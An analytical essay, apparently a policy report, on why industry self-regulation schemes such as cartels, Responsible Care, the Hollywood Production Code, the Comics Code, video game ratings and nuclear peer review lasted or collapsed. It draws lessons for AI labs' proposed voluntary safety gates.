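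### How long do cartels last?

We have decades of data on cartels, but not on AI gates. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed the published research, which includes large samples of cartels from court records and international agreements, and added 19 industries that scholars had studied in depth. In the large samples, average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. The 19 industries had 50 cartels, which lasted 14 years on average, with a median of 6.

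Cartel lifespans vary widely around these averages. Many cartels collapse in their first year, others last five or six years, and a few last for decades. An attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide lasted only from January to November 1990 because one major producer wouldn't cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

The reasons they ended are more surprising. In the 19 industries, new competitors entering the market broke up just over a third of the cartels, and disputes over the terms of the agreement about a quarter. War and legal action accounted for another quarter or so. Cheating finished off only three of the 50. (The large samples blame internal conflict more often, for between 24% and 59% of failures, but they lump cheating together with disagreements.)

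This suggests the delay before punishment may matter less than the payoffs. New entrants can also undermine a cartel by supplying the market from outside it. American salt producers tried repeatedly to form cartels in the nineteenth century, using legal and illegal tactics and some help from state regulators, but every attempt collapsed within a year or two because it was too easy to start making salt. An AI gate could fail the same way if users move to models from outside it, even if every member keeps the rules.

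Punishment still matters, as the bromine trade showed. Dow Chemical had agreed with German producers to leave some regions to them. When a world war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow, and Dow started selling in their regions.

Members of successful cartels prefer monitoring each other to fighting. Citric acid producers, who fixed prices from 1991 to 1995, shared their sales figures every month, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy the following year from one that had fallen short. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with a compensation scheme for swings in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," they concluded. An AI equivalent might compensate a lab when the rules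 delay its model, but the descriptions of the White House Accord and SAFA mention no such scheme.

The 2011 study also bears on d. Changes in how heavily an individual firm discounted the future significantly affected how long a cartel lasted, but market interest rates did not. That is worrying for labs with large bills. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed up to $517 billion of compute agreements in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. A company that owes that much may find it hard to wait for the rewards of good behaviour.

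These figures need some caution. Prosecutors chose some of the samples, and undetected cartels may differ. Researchers chose the 19 industries, probably with a preference for interesting ones. Estimates for international cartels of the 1990s range from about 5.4 years in Levenstein and Suslow's earlier work to eight years for their 2011 sample, as reported in Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency*. Some agreements also formally remain in force after firms have stopped following them, and the lowest average, 3.7 years, comes from a study that looked for an actual event that ended or restructured each cartel. Most importantly, members of all these cartels gained from higher prices. A gate that costs its members money should, other things equal, not last as long.

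Encouragingly, cartels with more experience tend to last longer. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade, mostly without success, before forming a cartel with better controls in 1894. The one they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years. Even if a first AI scheme collapsed quickly, the labs might learn from it how to build a second.

### Responsible Care

The closest precedent for the AI industry's pledges is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Public opinion of American chemical companies fell sharply in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 by creating Responsible Care and requiring every member to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes, covering more than 100 management practices.

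It had no emission targets. Companies chose their own goals, and could in theory meet a duty to reduce waste by using less paper in the office. Once a year they graded their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the first major study it had never expelled a member for falling short.

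King and Lenox published that study in 2000 as *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were in Responsible Care. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

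Members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members kept to about their old rate. The result became statistically insignificant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that relied only on the few companies that joined or left. So the study is good evidence that the programme didn't speed members up, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start.

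Members were bigger and better known than other chemical firms, and they polluted more than was typical for their sector. Economists call this adverse selection. When any firm can join, membership is worth most to firms with poor records to hide, because it lets them look like everyone else. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection among the main problems of self-regulation, along with free riding and members who join but don't make the effort. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes and concluded that those without explicit sanctions were the most exposed to it.

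However, Responsible Care isn't a pure case of adverse selection. Its first members already belonged to the trade association and had to adopt the programme or leave. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join afterwards or that clean ones left.

An AI scheme would face the same risk. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Nash also observes that firms can get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. The Frontier Model Forum's entry requirements offer some protection, but the White House Accord has no comparable requirements, and a lab could sign it mainly to reassure customers.

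The chemical industry eventually tightened its rules. In a reply to King and Lenox's findings, printed in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that third parties verified. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

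But the research depended on a law that made plants report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. No equivalent law lets researchers compare AI labs that signed the Accord with those that didn't.

### The threat of a law

Responsible Care had another motive, which was to stop the government doing something worse. The industry knew after Bhopal that it had to act quickly "to head off an avalanche of regulation", as Basta put it in the trade press. King's work at Tuck likewise finds that effective programmes lean on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government rules. (The nuclear industry's peer-review body, which had a federal regulator behind it, did better than Responsible Care.)

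Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) models how firms regulate themselves to head off a law. Firms first decide how much pollution to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether to organise and lobby for a law, which is expensive. If it does, a political contest settles how strict the law will be. Firms can avoid the contest by cleaning up just enough that lobbying is no longer worth the public's trouble. The easier it is for people to organise, the more firms have to clean up. Using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, they found that a greater threat led companies to cut toxic releases.

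*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory body that decides how often to investigate its members for cheating customers and how severely to punish them. Because the body works for its members, it is more lenient than customers would want. If the government might run its own investigations, the body becomes stricter, but only enough to keep the government out.

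Both models imply that self-regulation will be about as strong as the threat behind it. In the worked example, P is low partly because a breach could lead to a costly law. If that threat fades and P rises from 80 to 95, the delay the firm tolerates falls from about 11 months to about 3, even though the rules haven't changed. The body also has less reason to look for breaches.

There is some evidence for this in AI. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, it said that governments had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that federal discussions of safety had made little progress, Firstpost reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. But Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation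 were already well known by February and weren't his main reason, so the fading threat of regulation can explain only part of the decision.

The threat of legislation has grown since the summer, with the attack on Hugging Face and several bills in Congress, and the industry's interest in policing itself has grown with it. If these models are right, the labs would set up a body just strict enough to satisfy whoever might otherwise legislate. For now, it wouldn't have to be very strict, because the White House told the labs to find a consensus among themselves first.

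The models assume that firms want to avoid regulation, which doesn't fit Anthropic and OpenAI, since both have asked for binding rules. Companies that want a law have no reason to fear one, so the threat should mainly affect opponents such as Meta. Even they will respond only if they think their own conduct will affect whether Congress acts. One polluter among 1,500 chemical firms could reasonably assume that it wouldn't, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, and a serious accident at one could well lead Congress to regulate them all.

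## Why did earlier industry-run gates collapse?

Three industry schemes in American entertainment controlled who could make a product or get it to customers, which is closer to what the AI labs are considering than the price-fixing of most cartels. The Motion Picture Patents Company controlled film-making from 1909, Hollywood's Production Code controlled what cinemas showed from 1934, and the Comics Code controlled what reached newsstands from 1954. All three lost control years before they formally ended.

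### The Motion Picture Patents Company

By 1908, lawsuits had worn out the American film business. Thomas Edison's company and its rival Biograph each held patents that could stop the other from working. According to *A Game of Freeze-Out*, a chapter in a history of early American cinema, they settled by putting sixteen patents, covering film stock, cameras and projectors, into a holding company whose rules took effect on 1 January 1909. Edison and Biograph owned nearly all of it in equal shares. The company, soon known as the Trust, sold licences to producers, cinemas, and the exchanges that rented films to cinemas. Edison Papers' *The Motion Picture Patents Company* lists nine licensed producers and one importer.

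The Trust's strongest control was over raw film. Eastman Kodak agreed to supply the American film trade only through the Trust's licensees. This is the closest precedent for restricting compute, since nobody could make a picture without raw film and very few companies could manufacture it. Raw film was in one way easier to control than chips, because producers used it up with every picture and had to keep buying more, while a lab that has bought chips can run them for years.

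A producer without a licence from the Trust could not get Eastman film and could expect a lawsuit over its camera. According to *General Flimco and the Pushcart Peddlers*, a later chapter of the same history, an exchange could lose its licence immediately for breaking a rule, or on 14 days' notice for no reason. Cinemas paid about $2 a week and promised to show only licensed films. The Trust initially licensed 80% of the country's exchanges, according to Terra Media, an online chronology.

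The unlicensed producers, who called themselves independents, at first bought Eastman film under the counter and hijacked shipments meant for export, which was expensive and unreliable. By September 1909, Jules Brulatour, the agent for the French manufacturer Lumière, had signed them up for a steady supply of its film. By then the Trust had kept its rivals short of raw film for about eight months.

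Lumière's film was probably worse than Eastman's. When Carl Laemmle's IMP, a leading independent, switched to Eastman in 1911, a reviewer noticed that its pictures had become sharper. But audiences had been buying tickets for the blurrier ones. A substitute for a restricted input only has to be good enough to make a product that sells, and the same would be true of a second-best chip.

The independents got round the camera patents by deception. Several ordered a Bianchi camera, which its inventor had designed to avoid Edison's patents, and then shot their films on cameras that infringed them. The Bianchi's own picture "jumped all over the screen", as the cameraman Arthur Miller remembered. In 1910 experts from the trade paper *Moving Picture World* inspected it at two studios, shot test films with it, and concluded that it worked well. (Anyone planning to audit AI labs might find this discouraging.)

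The Trust also created some of its own competition by turning people away. Edwin Thanhouser, an experienced theatre manager, applied unsuccessfully for a licence. He started a studio anyway, and within two months critics were praising its films. Exchange owners who resented the Trust's terms became producers too. Laemmle joined the licensed exchanges but had left by April 1909.

By June 1910 the independents were releasing 21 reels a week, compared with the licensed companies' 30, and supplying an estimated 3,000 cinemas, compared with 7,000. The average cinema showed three reels a day and changed them daily, so it needed 21 a week and could now fill its whole programme without the Trust. The independents later claimed to have won half the business in 1910, which *General Flimco and the Pushcart Peddlers* describes as an exaggeration.

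Once cinemas could get films elsewhere, the rules became hard to enforce. In Los Angeles in the spring of 1911, General Film, the distribution company that the Trust's members had set up, limited licensed cinemas to three reels for a five-cent ticket and four for ten cents. The independents refused to follow the limit and took some of the licensed cinemas' business. In Boston, cinema owners had stopped renewing their licences by March 1911 but kept showing licensed films. General Film's exchanges hesitated to punish them because doing so would lose the exchanges customers.

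There were also stories of projectionists who collected licensed reels, swapped one at an independent exchange and swapped it back in the morning. Laemmle, who was good at publicity, may have spread these. The *Moving Picture World* is not a neutral source either, since it turned against the Trust after the licensed producers withdrew their advertising in October 1910. But the Trust kept tightening its rules on returning old films, which suggests that films were leaking out of the licensed system.

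A safety rule that also excludes competitors can discredit the people who asked for it if it doesn't work. Ordinary film caught fire easily, and in 1909 Eastman introduced a version that didn't. The independents couldn't openly buy it. Newark, New Jersey, then ruled that from January 1910 cinemas could show only the safer film, and the Trust may well have been behind the rule. But the new film dried out and broke. The Trust had to go back to the flammable kind and warn everyone who handled it, while trying not to alarm the fire officials it had just lectured.

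### Why Eastman changed sides

On 14 February 1911 Eastman and the Trust amended their contract so that Eastman could sell to the independents. Photoplay's *The Romantic History of the Motion Picture* (1924) tells the story behind it. Brulatour had asked the Trust to allow such sales for a fee, and was told that the independents would soon be in jail and wouldn't need film. He then guaranteed George Eastman that the independents would buy a million feet a week, and Eastman agreed to take the matter up with the Trust.

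The independents were also complaining loudly about restraint of trade, and *Photoplay* judges that keeping the exclusive contract would have been politically and legally dangerous for both companies. The independents gladly paid about 5% more than the licensed producers did. *Photoplay* published its account thirteen years later and clearly enjoyed a good story, so the conversations may not be exact. The commercial logic is easy to believe, though. Brulatour had been selling the independents Lumière's film, so Eastman's refusal to supply them no longer kept them out of business and just sent their orders to a French competitor.

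So the outside supply came first and changed the supplier's interest. Before September 1909 the exclusive contract cost Eastman little, because the independents were few and small. By 1911 it was costing Eastman a large and growing market, and no longer protected the licensed producers much. (Whether today's chip suppliers would face a similar choice is a matter for the next section but one.)

### What the courts added

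The Trust began losing its patents in 1912, when Judge Learned Hand ruled that one of the most important ones, for a loop that stops film from tearing, didn't cover cameras. The independents could now use good cameras openly. That August, the federal government sued the Trust for monopoly. William Fox, the last licensed exchange owner to resist selling out to General Film, had helped bring about the government's suit by suing first.

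The district court ruled against the Trust on 1 October 1915. Its decree of January 1916, in *The United States of America, Petitioner, vs. Motion Picture Patents Company*, declared all the licences illegal, including those for producers, exchanges, cinemas and projector makers, and prohibited the defendants from forming any similar combination.

The Trust had required a projector manufacturer to fix a plate to every machine it sold, stating that the buyer could use it only to show licensed films. When a New York cinema used one to show films from Universal, an independent, the Trust sued. In its 1917 ruling in *Motion Picture Patents Co. v. Universal Film Mfg. Co.*, the Supreme Court held that a patent on a machine gives its owner no control over what people run through it, and that the owner can't use a notice to add conditions after the sale. By then 40,000 of these projectors were in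 use, and the parties accepted that no other mechanism worked well, so a win might have given the Trust a second chance at controlling cinemas.

These two decisions made it very hard to rebuild the Trust, but they came too late to explain its failure. *General Flimco and the Pushcart Peddlers* concludes that the Trust had lost its power to monopolise by the time the government sued. *The Lid Comes Off*, from the same history, adds that the licensed companies had become unhappy with their own system. General Film paid the same price for a film however much it cost to make, and struggled to handle the long feature films that audiences began to want. In April 1913 the importer Eclectic brought in a twelve-reel *Les Misérables*. Eclectic belonged to Pathé, the largest of the licensed producers, which did not admit this in the American trade press until the following year.

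The Trust's control over who could make and show films seems to have lasted about two years, and its control over raw film about eight months. The Edison Papers say a monopoly seemed possible for a few months, and *A History of the Movies* (1931) describes cinema owners openly defying the Trust within two years. The legal structure survived until 1916. By the time General Film went bankrupt in 1919, some of the former independents were moving toward an even tighter system of their own (Jarrett 2019).

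### The Hollywood Production Code

That later system helped the studios hold off government censorship. American cities and states had been banning films since 1907, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that films weren't protected as free speech. In 1921 alone, legislators in 37 states introduced nearly a hundred censorship bills, according to American Heritage's *Hollywood Cleans Up Its Act*. The next year the studios formed a trade association under Will Hays, a former postmaster general, largely to keep the censors away.

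Hays spent twelve years on rules that didn't work. In 1924 the association asked producers to submit books and plays before adapting them. It rejected 67 in the first year, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. In 1927 it added a list of forbidden and delicate subjects. Producers disliked the list, and two years later they were submitting only 21% of their scripts, according to *Not Yet Rated* (Piepenburg, 2018). The Production Code followed in 1930, but at first a producer who lost a decision could appeal to a panel of studio executives, who would soon want decisions against their own films overturned.

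The Catholic Church made it expensive for studios to ignore the Code. Its bishops organised the Legion of Decency, and between seven and nine million people signed a pledge to stay away from indecent films. In Philadelphia, where the cardinal told Catholics not to go to the cinema at all, takings fell by about 40%. Several studios were already close to bankruptcy. In 1934 the studios abolished the appeals panel and agreed to a $25,000 fine for making, distributing or showing a film without the association's seal of approval.

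The studios could enforce the seal because they owned the best cinemas. Five of them, Paramount, Fox, Warner Brothers, RKO and Loew's (the owner of MGM), had 70% of the first-run cinemas in the big cities and agreed to show only approved films. Other cinemas chose films based on their first-run earnings, so a film that the big chains didn't show was unlikely to do well anywhere. The fine was probably the weaker threat. It applied only to members, and the association's lawyers later recommended dropping it because it might break antitrust law.

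Joseph Breen, who ran the Code office, rarely had to refuse a finished film. Between 1935 and 1945 his staff rejected 40 submissions out of nearly 6,000, and later approved 13 of those. They exercised most of their control earlier, over scripts. MGM could film *Anna Karenina* once it had removed the illegitimate child and agreed not to set scenes in Anna's bedroom. A Joan Crawford film was retitled from *Infidelity* to *Fidelity*, with no change to its contents. A count of refusals would not include these earlier interventions, as Rosenbacke and colleagues warn.

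By the late 1940s about 95% of American films went through Breen's office. Independent producers complained that it was easier on the big studios. Mary Pickford, a co-owner of the distributor United Artists, said so publicly in 1946. Howard Hughes sued after the association withdrew its approval from *The Outlaw* because his advertisements focused on Jane Russell's figure. He argued that the big studios had got away with similar material. The court declined to help him, calling his aim selfish.

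### From a ban to a rating

The Supreme Court broke the studios' hold on cinemas in 1948, in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*. It found that the studios had conspired to fix ticket prices, had pooled cinemas that should have competed, and had favoured large chains over small independents. The ruling did not abolish the Code, but the studios had to separate from their cinemas over the following years, so the people who enforced the Code no longer owned the cinemas.

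In 1952 the Supreme Court reversed its 1915 ruling and held that films were protected speech. This weakened the state and city censors that had led the studios to accept the Production Code. Later rulings narrowed what counted as obscene, and one in 1965 limited the power of censorship boards to delay a film indefinitely.

In 1953, after Breen's office refused a seal to *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy by Otto Preminger, United Artists resigned from the association and released the film anyway. The company had owned no cinema chain even before the Paramount ruling, so it had less to lose than the five big studios. Frank Sinatra then got an Oscar nomination for playing a heroin addict in *The Man with the Golden Arm*, which also had no seal, and *Some Like It Hot* succeeded without one in 1959.

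Meanwhile, television was taking the family audience. Films had to offer something people couldn't see at home, and foreign films already did. Breen left in 1954, and his successor was more lenient. In 1956 the office approved *Baby Doll* even though the Legion of Decency had condemned it. Catholics in Albany were forbidden for six months to enter any cinema that had shown the film, but American Heritage observes that by then a boycott was as likely to sell tickets as to lose them.

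Jack Valenti, who took over the association in 1966, replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968. The original categories were G for everyone, M for mature audiences, R for films that under-16s could see only with an adult, and X for films they couldn't see at all. Producers now submitted the finished film instead of a script. An unwelcome rating reduced their audience, whereas a rejection under the Code could have left them without a film to sell. They could also cut scenes and resubmit the film.

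The ratings kept some of the Code's power over cinemas. In 1981 members of the cinema owners' association, who ran about 85% of cinemas, were still refusing to show unrated films. But ratings are much easier to enforce than bans, because nobody has to stop unsuitable films from being made, and a film that goes unrated does limited damage to the system. The equivalent for AI would be a body that described a model's risks and let customers decide whether to use it. This might last, but it wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

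American Heritage says the Code's enforcement system held up for thirty years. That seems generous, because a distributor openly defied the Code in 1953, after nineteen years, and was not ruined. Some studios kept following it out of habit or caution. For another fifteen years the Code could still delay and soften films, but it could no longer keep them out of cinemas.

### The Comics Code

American comic books set off a similar panic in 1954. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comics for juvenile crime, and a Senate subcommittee held televised hearings. Most publishers responded that autumn by forming the Comics Magazine Association of America and adopting a code. It forbade the words "horror" and "terror" in titles, banned vampires and werewolves, and required good to triumph over evil. Reviewers read each comic before printing, and approved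 comics carried a seal on the cover.

The publishers funded the office, but regional wholesalers controlled which comics reached newsstands, drugstores and sweet shops. The wholesalers also handled newspapers and magazines, and they didn't want to be picketed over a ten-cent comic. Many refused comics without the seal or sent the bundles back unopened, so a publisher that ignored the association might not be able to sell its comics.

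William Gaines, whose company EC published the most notorious horror comics, cancelled those titles and tried others without the seal. When wholesalers wouldn't carry them, he joined the association. He soon gave up on comic books and kept *Mad*, which didn't need the seal because he had turned it into a magazine. Dell, the largest publisher of the time, never joined and didn't suffer for it, because its Disney and other children's comics already had a wholesome reputation. Wholesalers wanted to avoid complaints, and the seal was a convenient way to do that.

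Publishers first got around the Code by selling outside the newsstands. In the late 1960s underground cartoonists sold comics full of sex and drugs through record shops and drug paraphernalia shops. In 1971 the US health department asked Marvel for a story against drug abuse. The Code didn't allow drugs even in a warning, so Marvel published three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man* without the seal. The issues sold well, and the association relaxed its rules the same year. At this stage publishers still wanted the seal enough to change the Code instead of leaving it.

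Specialist comic shops changed that. In the early 1970s Phil Seuling, who organised comics conventions in New York, arranged to buy directly from publishers and supply the shops himself. In exchange for a bigger discount, the shops gave up the right newsstand wholesalers had to return unsold copies for credit. Publishers liked this because they knew how many copies they had really sold. The shops' customers were mostly fans, many of them adults, and the owners didn't need a seal to know what was in a comic.

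By the early 1980s Marvel and DC were producing series only for these shops, some of them without the seal, and new publishers were ignoring the Code. In 1984 DC took the seal off its horror series *Swamp Thing* and kept publishing it. The Code office continued to review the comics that publishers sent it. Marvel left in 2001, and the last two major members, DC and Archie, left in 2011.

The Comics Code controlled the trade for about 25 years and existed for 57. It lost control because publishers moved to another sales channel that happened to suit them better, and complying with the Code eventually stopped being worthwhile. No court struck it down, and no dramatic act of defiance ended it.

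### Which causes mattered most?

| Gate | Formal life | Years it really held | What first got round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents Company | 1909 to 1916 | about 2 | French raw film |
| Production Code, once enforced | 1934 to 1968 | about 19 | Cinemas free of the studios |
| Comics Code | 1954 to 2011 | about 25 | Specialist shops |

(The third column is a judgement, and a historian who wanted a complete collapse before stopping the clock would choose longer periods.)

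The two codes lasted far longer than the Trust, probably in part because of where they sat in the supply chain. The Trust tried to stop its competitors from making films at all, so they had nothing to lose by looking for another supplier. The codes let people keep making films and comics, on conditions most could accept. They also controlled the route to customers, which was harder to replace than film stock that could be imported from France. It took a Supreme Court ruling to free the cinemas, and about twenty years for comic shops to become a real alternative.

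Losing control of distribution seems to have mattered more than changing tastes. The public already wanted racy films in the early 1930s, and studios made them, which is why the Legion of Decency existed. The Code still held for as long as the studios controlled the cinemas. In comics, looser attitudes in 1971 led only to a looser code, and publishers began to abandon it when they had other shops to sell through. But taste and television did give film producers a reason to use their new freedom. If family films had still been filling cinemas in 1953, fewer people would have wanted to show *The Moon Is Blue*.

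Histories of the Trust differ on which events mattered most. *Photoplay* treats Eastman's change of mind in 1911 as the start of a new era. *A History of the Movies* emphasises the independents' improving films and the staff they hired away from licensed studios, offering perhaps $125 a week to a director earning $75. *The Lid Comes Off* gives more weight to the court decisions of 1912 and to feature films. Lumière's film stock is the most likely main cause, because it came before all of these. Without it, the independents would have had little to film on, and Eastman would have had less reason to want their business. The court decisions mainly made permanent a defeat that the Trust had already suffered.

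Cheating by members was not the main problem in any of the three. The Trust kept almost the same licensed producers throughout, and even Pathé, which was quietly working around it by 1913, kept its licence. This matches what Levenstein and Suslow found in price-fixing cartels, where new competitors did far more damage than cheating members. Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie conclude in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* that self-regulation works best among a small number of similar firms with shared interests, under a credible threat of government action. The Trust shows a limit to this common advice. Its ten licensees had plenty of shared interests, and being few and similar helped them stick together, but it couldn't stop outsiders from making films.

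The threat of government action helps explain the Production Code. The studios adopted it to head off censors, and it weakened after the courts had weakened the censors. The reasons for replacing it with ratings are more disputed. Valenti, who ended the Code, mentioned possible government intervention but put more emphasis on weaker studios, more independent directors and a changing culture. Piepenburg suspects that fear of government was the main motive. In spring 1968, the Supreme Court struck down a Dallas scheme for classifying films by age because it was too vague, but left cities free to write better ones. Valenti believed that as many as forty local boards were preparing to do so, and the studios' association had its own ratings by autumn. Piepenburg is probably right about why the ratings arrived when they did. But the old ban had been failing since 1953, and Valenti's point about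 weaker studios explains that better than fear of new boards in 1968.

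## Why have some industry-run gates lasted?

Other industry-run gates are still working. American nuclear operators have inspected one another since 1979, and video game companies have rated their games by age since 1994. Browser makers decide which firms may vouch for the identity of websites. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' orders, though many orders go to companies that don't. In each of the three stronger schemes, the gatekeeper loses little by refusing, or a government backs the refusal. DNA screening, the weakest of the four, has had neither advantage for most of its history.

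### Video game ratings

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) began in 1994, after senators held hearings on violent games and threatened to legislate. A publisher shows the board what is in a game, and the board gives it a rating, such as M for players of 17 and over. No federal law requires a rating, but Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo won't allow unrated games on their consoles, and the big shops won't stock them. A console runs only software that its maker has approved, so a publisher who dislikes the rules can't switch to another supplier, as the independent film producers did when they bought French film stock.

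Refusal can be expensive. In 2005 a hobbyist found a sex scene hidden in the files of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The board changed the rating from M to adults only, large chains took the game off their shelves, and the publisher had to produce a clean version. (The board had missed the scene because it relied on what the publisher disclosed.)

The age limits also depend on shop staff, and there is unusually good evidence on whether staff enforce them. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began sending children aged 13 to 16 into shops alone to try to buy M-rated games.

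| Survey | Children who managed to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 84% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| Mid-2000s | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The figure for 2000 comes from *FTC Survey* by the Entertainment Merchants Association, the shops' own trade body, which calls the result an unpleasant surprise. Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games* gives the same figure, while Kotaku gives 80%. By either figure, the age limit hardly worked in shops for the ratings' first six years.

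The change probably came from checks on stores. Most of the big retailers joined an ESRB council that sends undercover shoppers to its members twice a year, according to the FTC (2009). The ESRB also seems to have run its own audits honestly. One in November 2007 found that shops followed their policies 76% of the time, Kotaku reports, and the government's survey the next year found 80%. In the mid-2000s survey, the FTC found that local and regional sellers sold to 63% of the children, compared with 35% for national chains.

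In the 2012 survey, the FTC reported that Target refused to sell an M-rated game on all 37 attempts but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of the children who tried. The two ratings have similar age limits, so general strictness at Target can't explain why it refused every game sale. Across all retailers, 30% of children could buy an R-rated DVD and 47% could buy a music CD with a warning label.

Games also offer a small test of the idea that self-regulation is only as strong as the threat of a law. In 2008 two members of Congress introduced a bill to fine shops $5,000 for ignoring the ratings. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent games to minors, which made such laws very hard to pass. If shops had been obeying only out of fear of a law, enforcement should have slipped, but a year later it hadn't. A year is a short time, though, and the FTC doesn't appear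 to have repeated the survey since.

Shops matter less now that people download most of their games. The console makers' online stores still require a rating, but Steam, the main store for PC games, doesn't require one from the ESRB. Ratings have survived partly because they restrict sales so little. A publisher can still sell a very violent game to adults, and the console maker loses almost no revenue by requiring a label.

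### Nuclear operators and their peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later described INPO's methods in detail when it considered the institute as a possible model for the oil industry.

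At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. Every two years a team of about 20 people studied a site's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks there. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and reviewed training, maintenance and whether the plant learned from its mistakes.

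Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Claims Journal (2010) reported that attendance was compulsory. Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with dozens of power stations, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his two reactors but knew less about two of his coal units.

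Embarrassment in front of peers is a real penalty, but INPO's members also face two stronger ones from their insurer. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, uses INPO's grades to charge well-run plants less. It also requires every plant owner to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight. No owner had ever tried to leave, and the commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did.

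The other penalty comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting trouble at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response and sent more inspectors and sharper letters. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel that INPO had convened condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

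That took more than three years, which would be far too slow to deter an AI lab in a race. Utilities had much less to gain from the delay. Most sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so a careless operator couldn't take its neighbours' customers in the meantime.

### Hostages of each other

Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, that chief executives wanted their colleagues to be this demanding because they had come to see unsafe utilities as a threat to all of them. The public and politicians don't distinguish carefully between reactor owners, so an accident at the worst-run plant could lead the government to close well-run ones or stop anyone from building more. Every operator therefore has a reason to find the weakest one and either help it or get its managers replaced. Before 1979, in Rees's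 account, each utility had kept to itself.

Later events support him. Camacho (2026) recalls in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan stalled plans for new American reactors and prompted Germany to give up nuclear power. American operators also share financial risk, because the Price-Anderson Act requires other reactor owners to contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance will pay. The commentator Jack Devanney calls this a suicide pact and thinks it explains INPO's strictness better than regulation does.

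Shared danger alone may not be enough, because an operator could still leave the work to others. INPO's grades make that harder by showing everyone who is falling behind. Safety also saves plants money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI lab that spends an extra month testing a model gets no comparable saving unless the testing prevents something expensive.

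INPO's results look impressive. In a report published by the NRC, INPO says that the typical plant was producing more than 91% of its maximum output and that most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and industrial accidents had fallen to a seventh of their 1980s rates. INPO can't take all the credit, because the NRC was regulating the same plants and the owners had commercial reasons to run them better. INPO's inspections also didn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and for taking its income from the firms it judges.

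INPO may now be facing its hardest test. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, but several start-ups that want to build new kinds of reactor have hesitated to join. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that the newcomers worry about protecting their designs, and that INPO was preparing non-disclosure agreements so that they could talk at all. These companies compete with one another for investors and customers, so they resemble AI labs more closely than the old utilities did.

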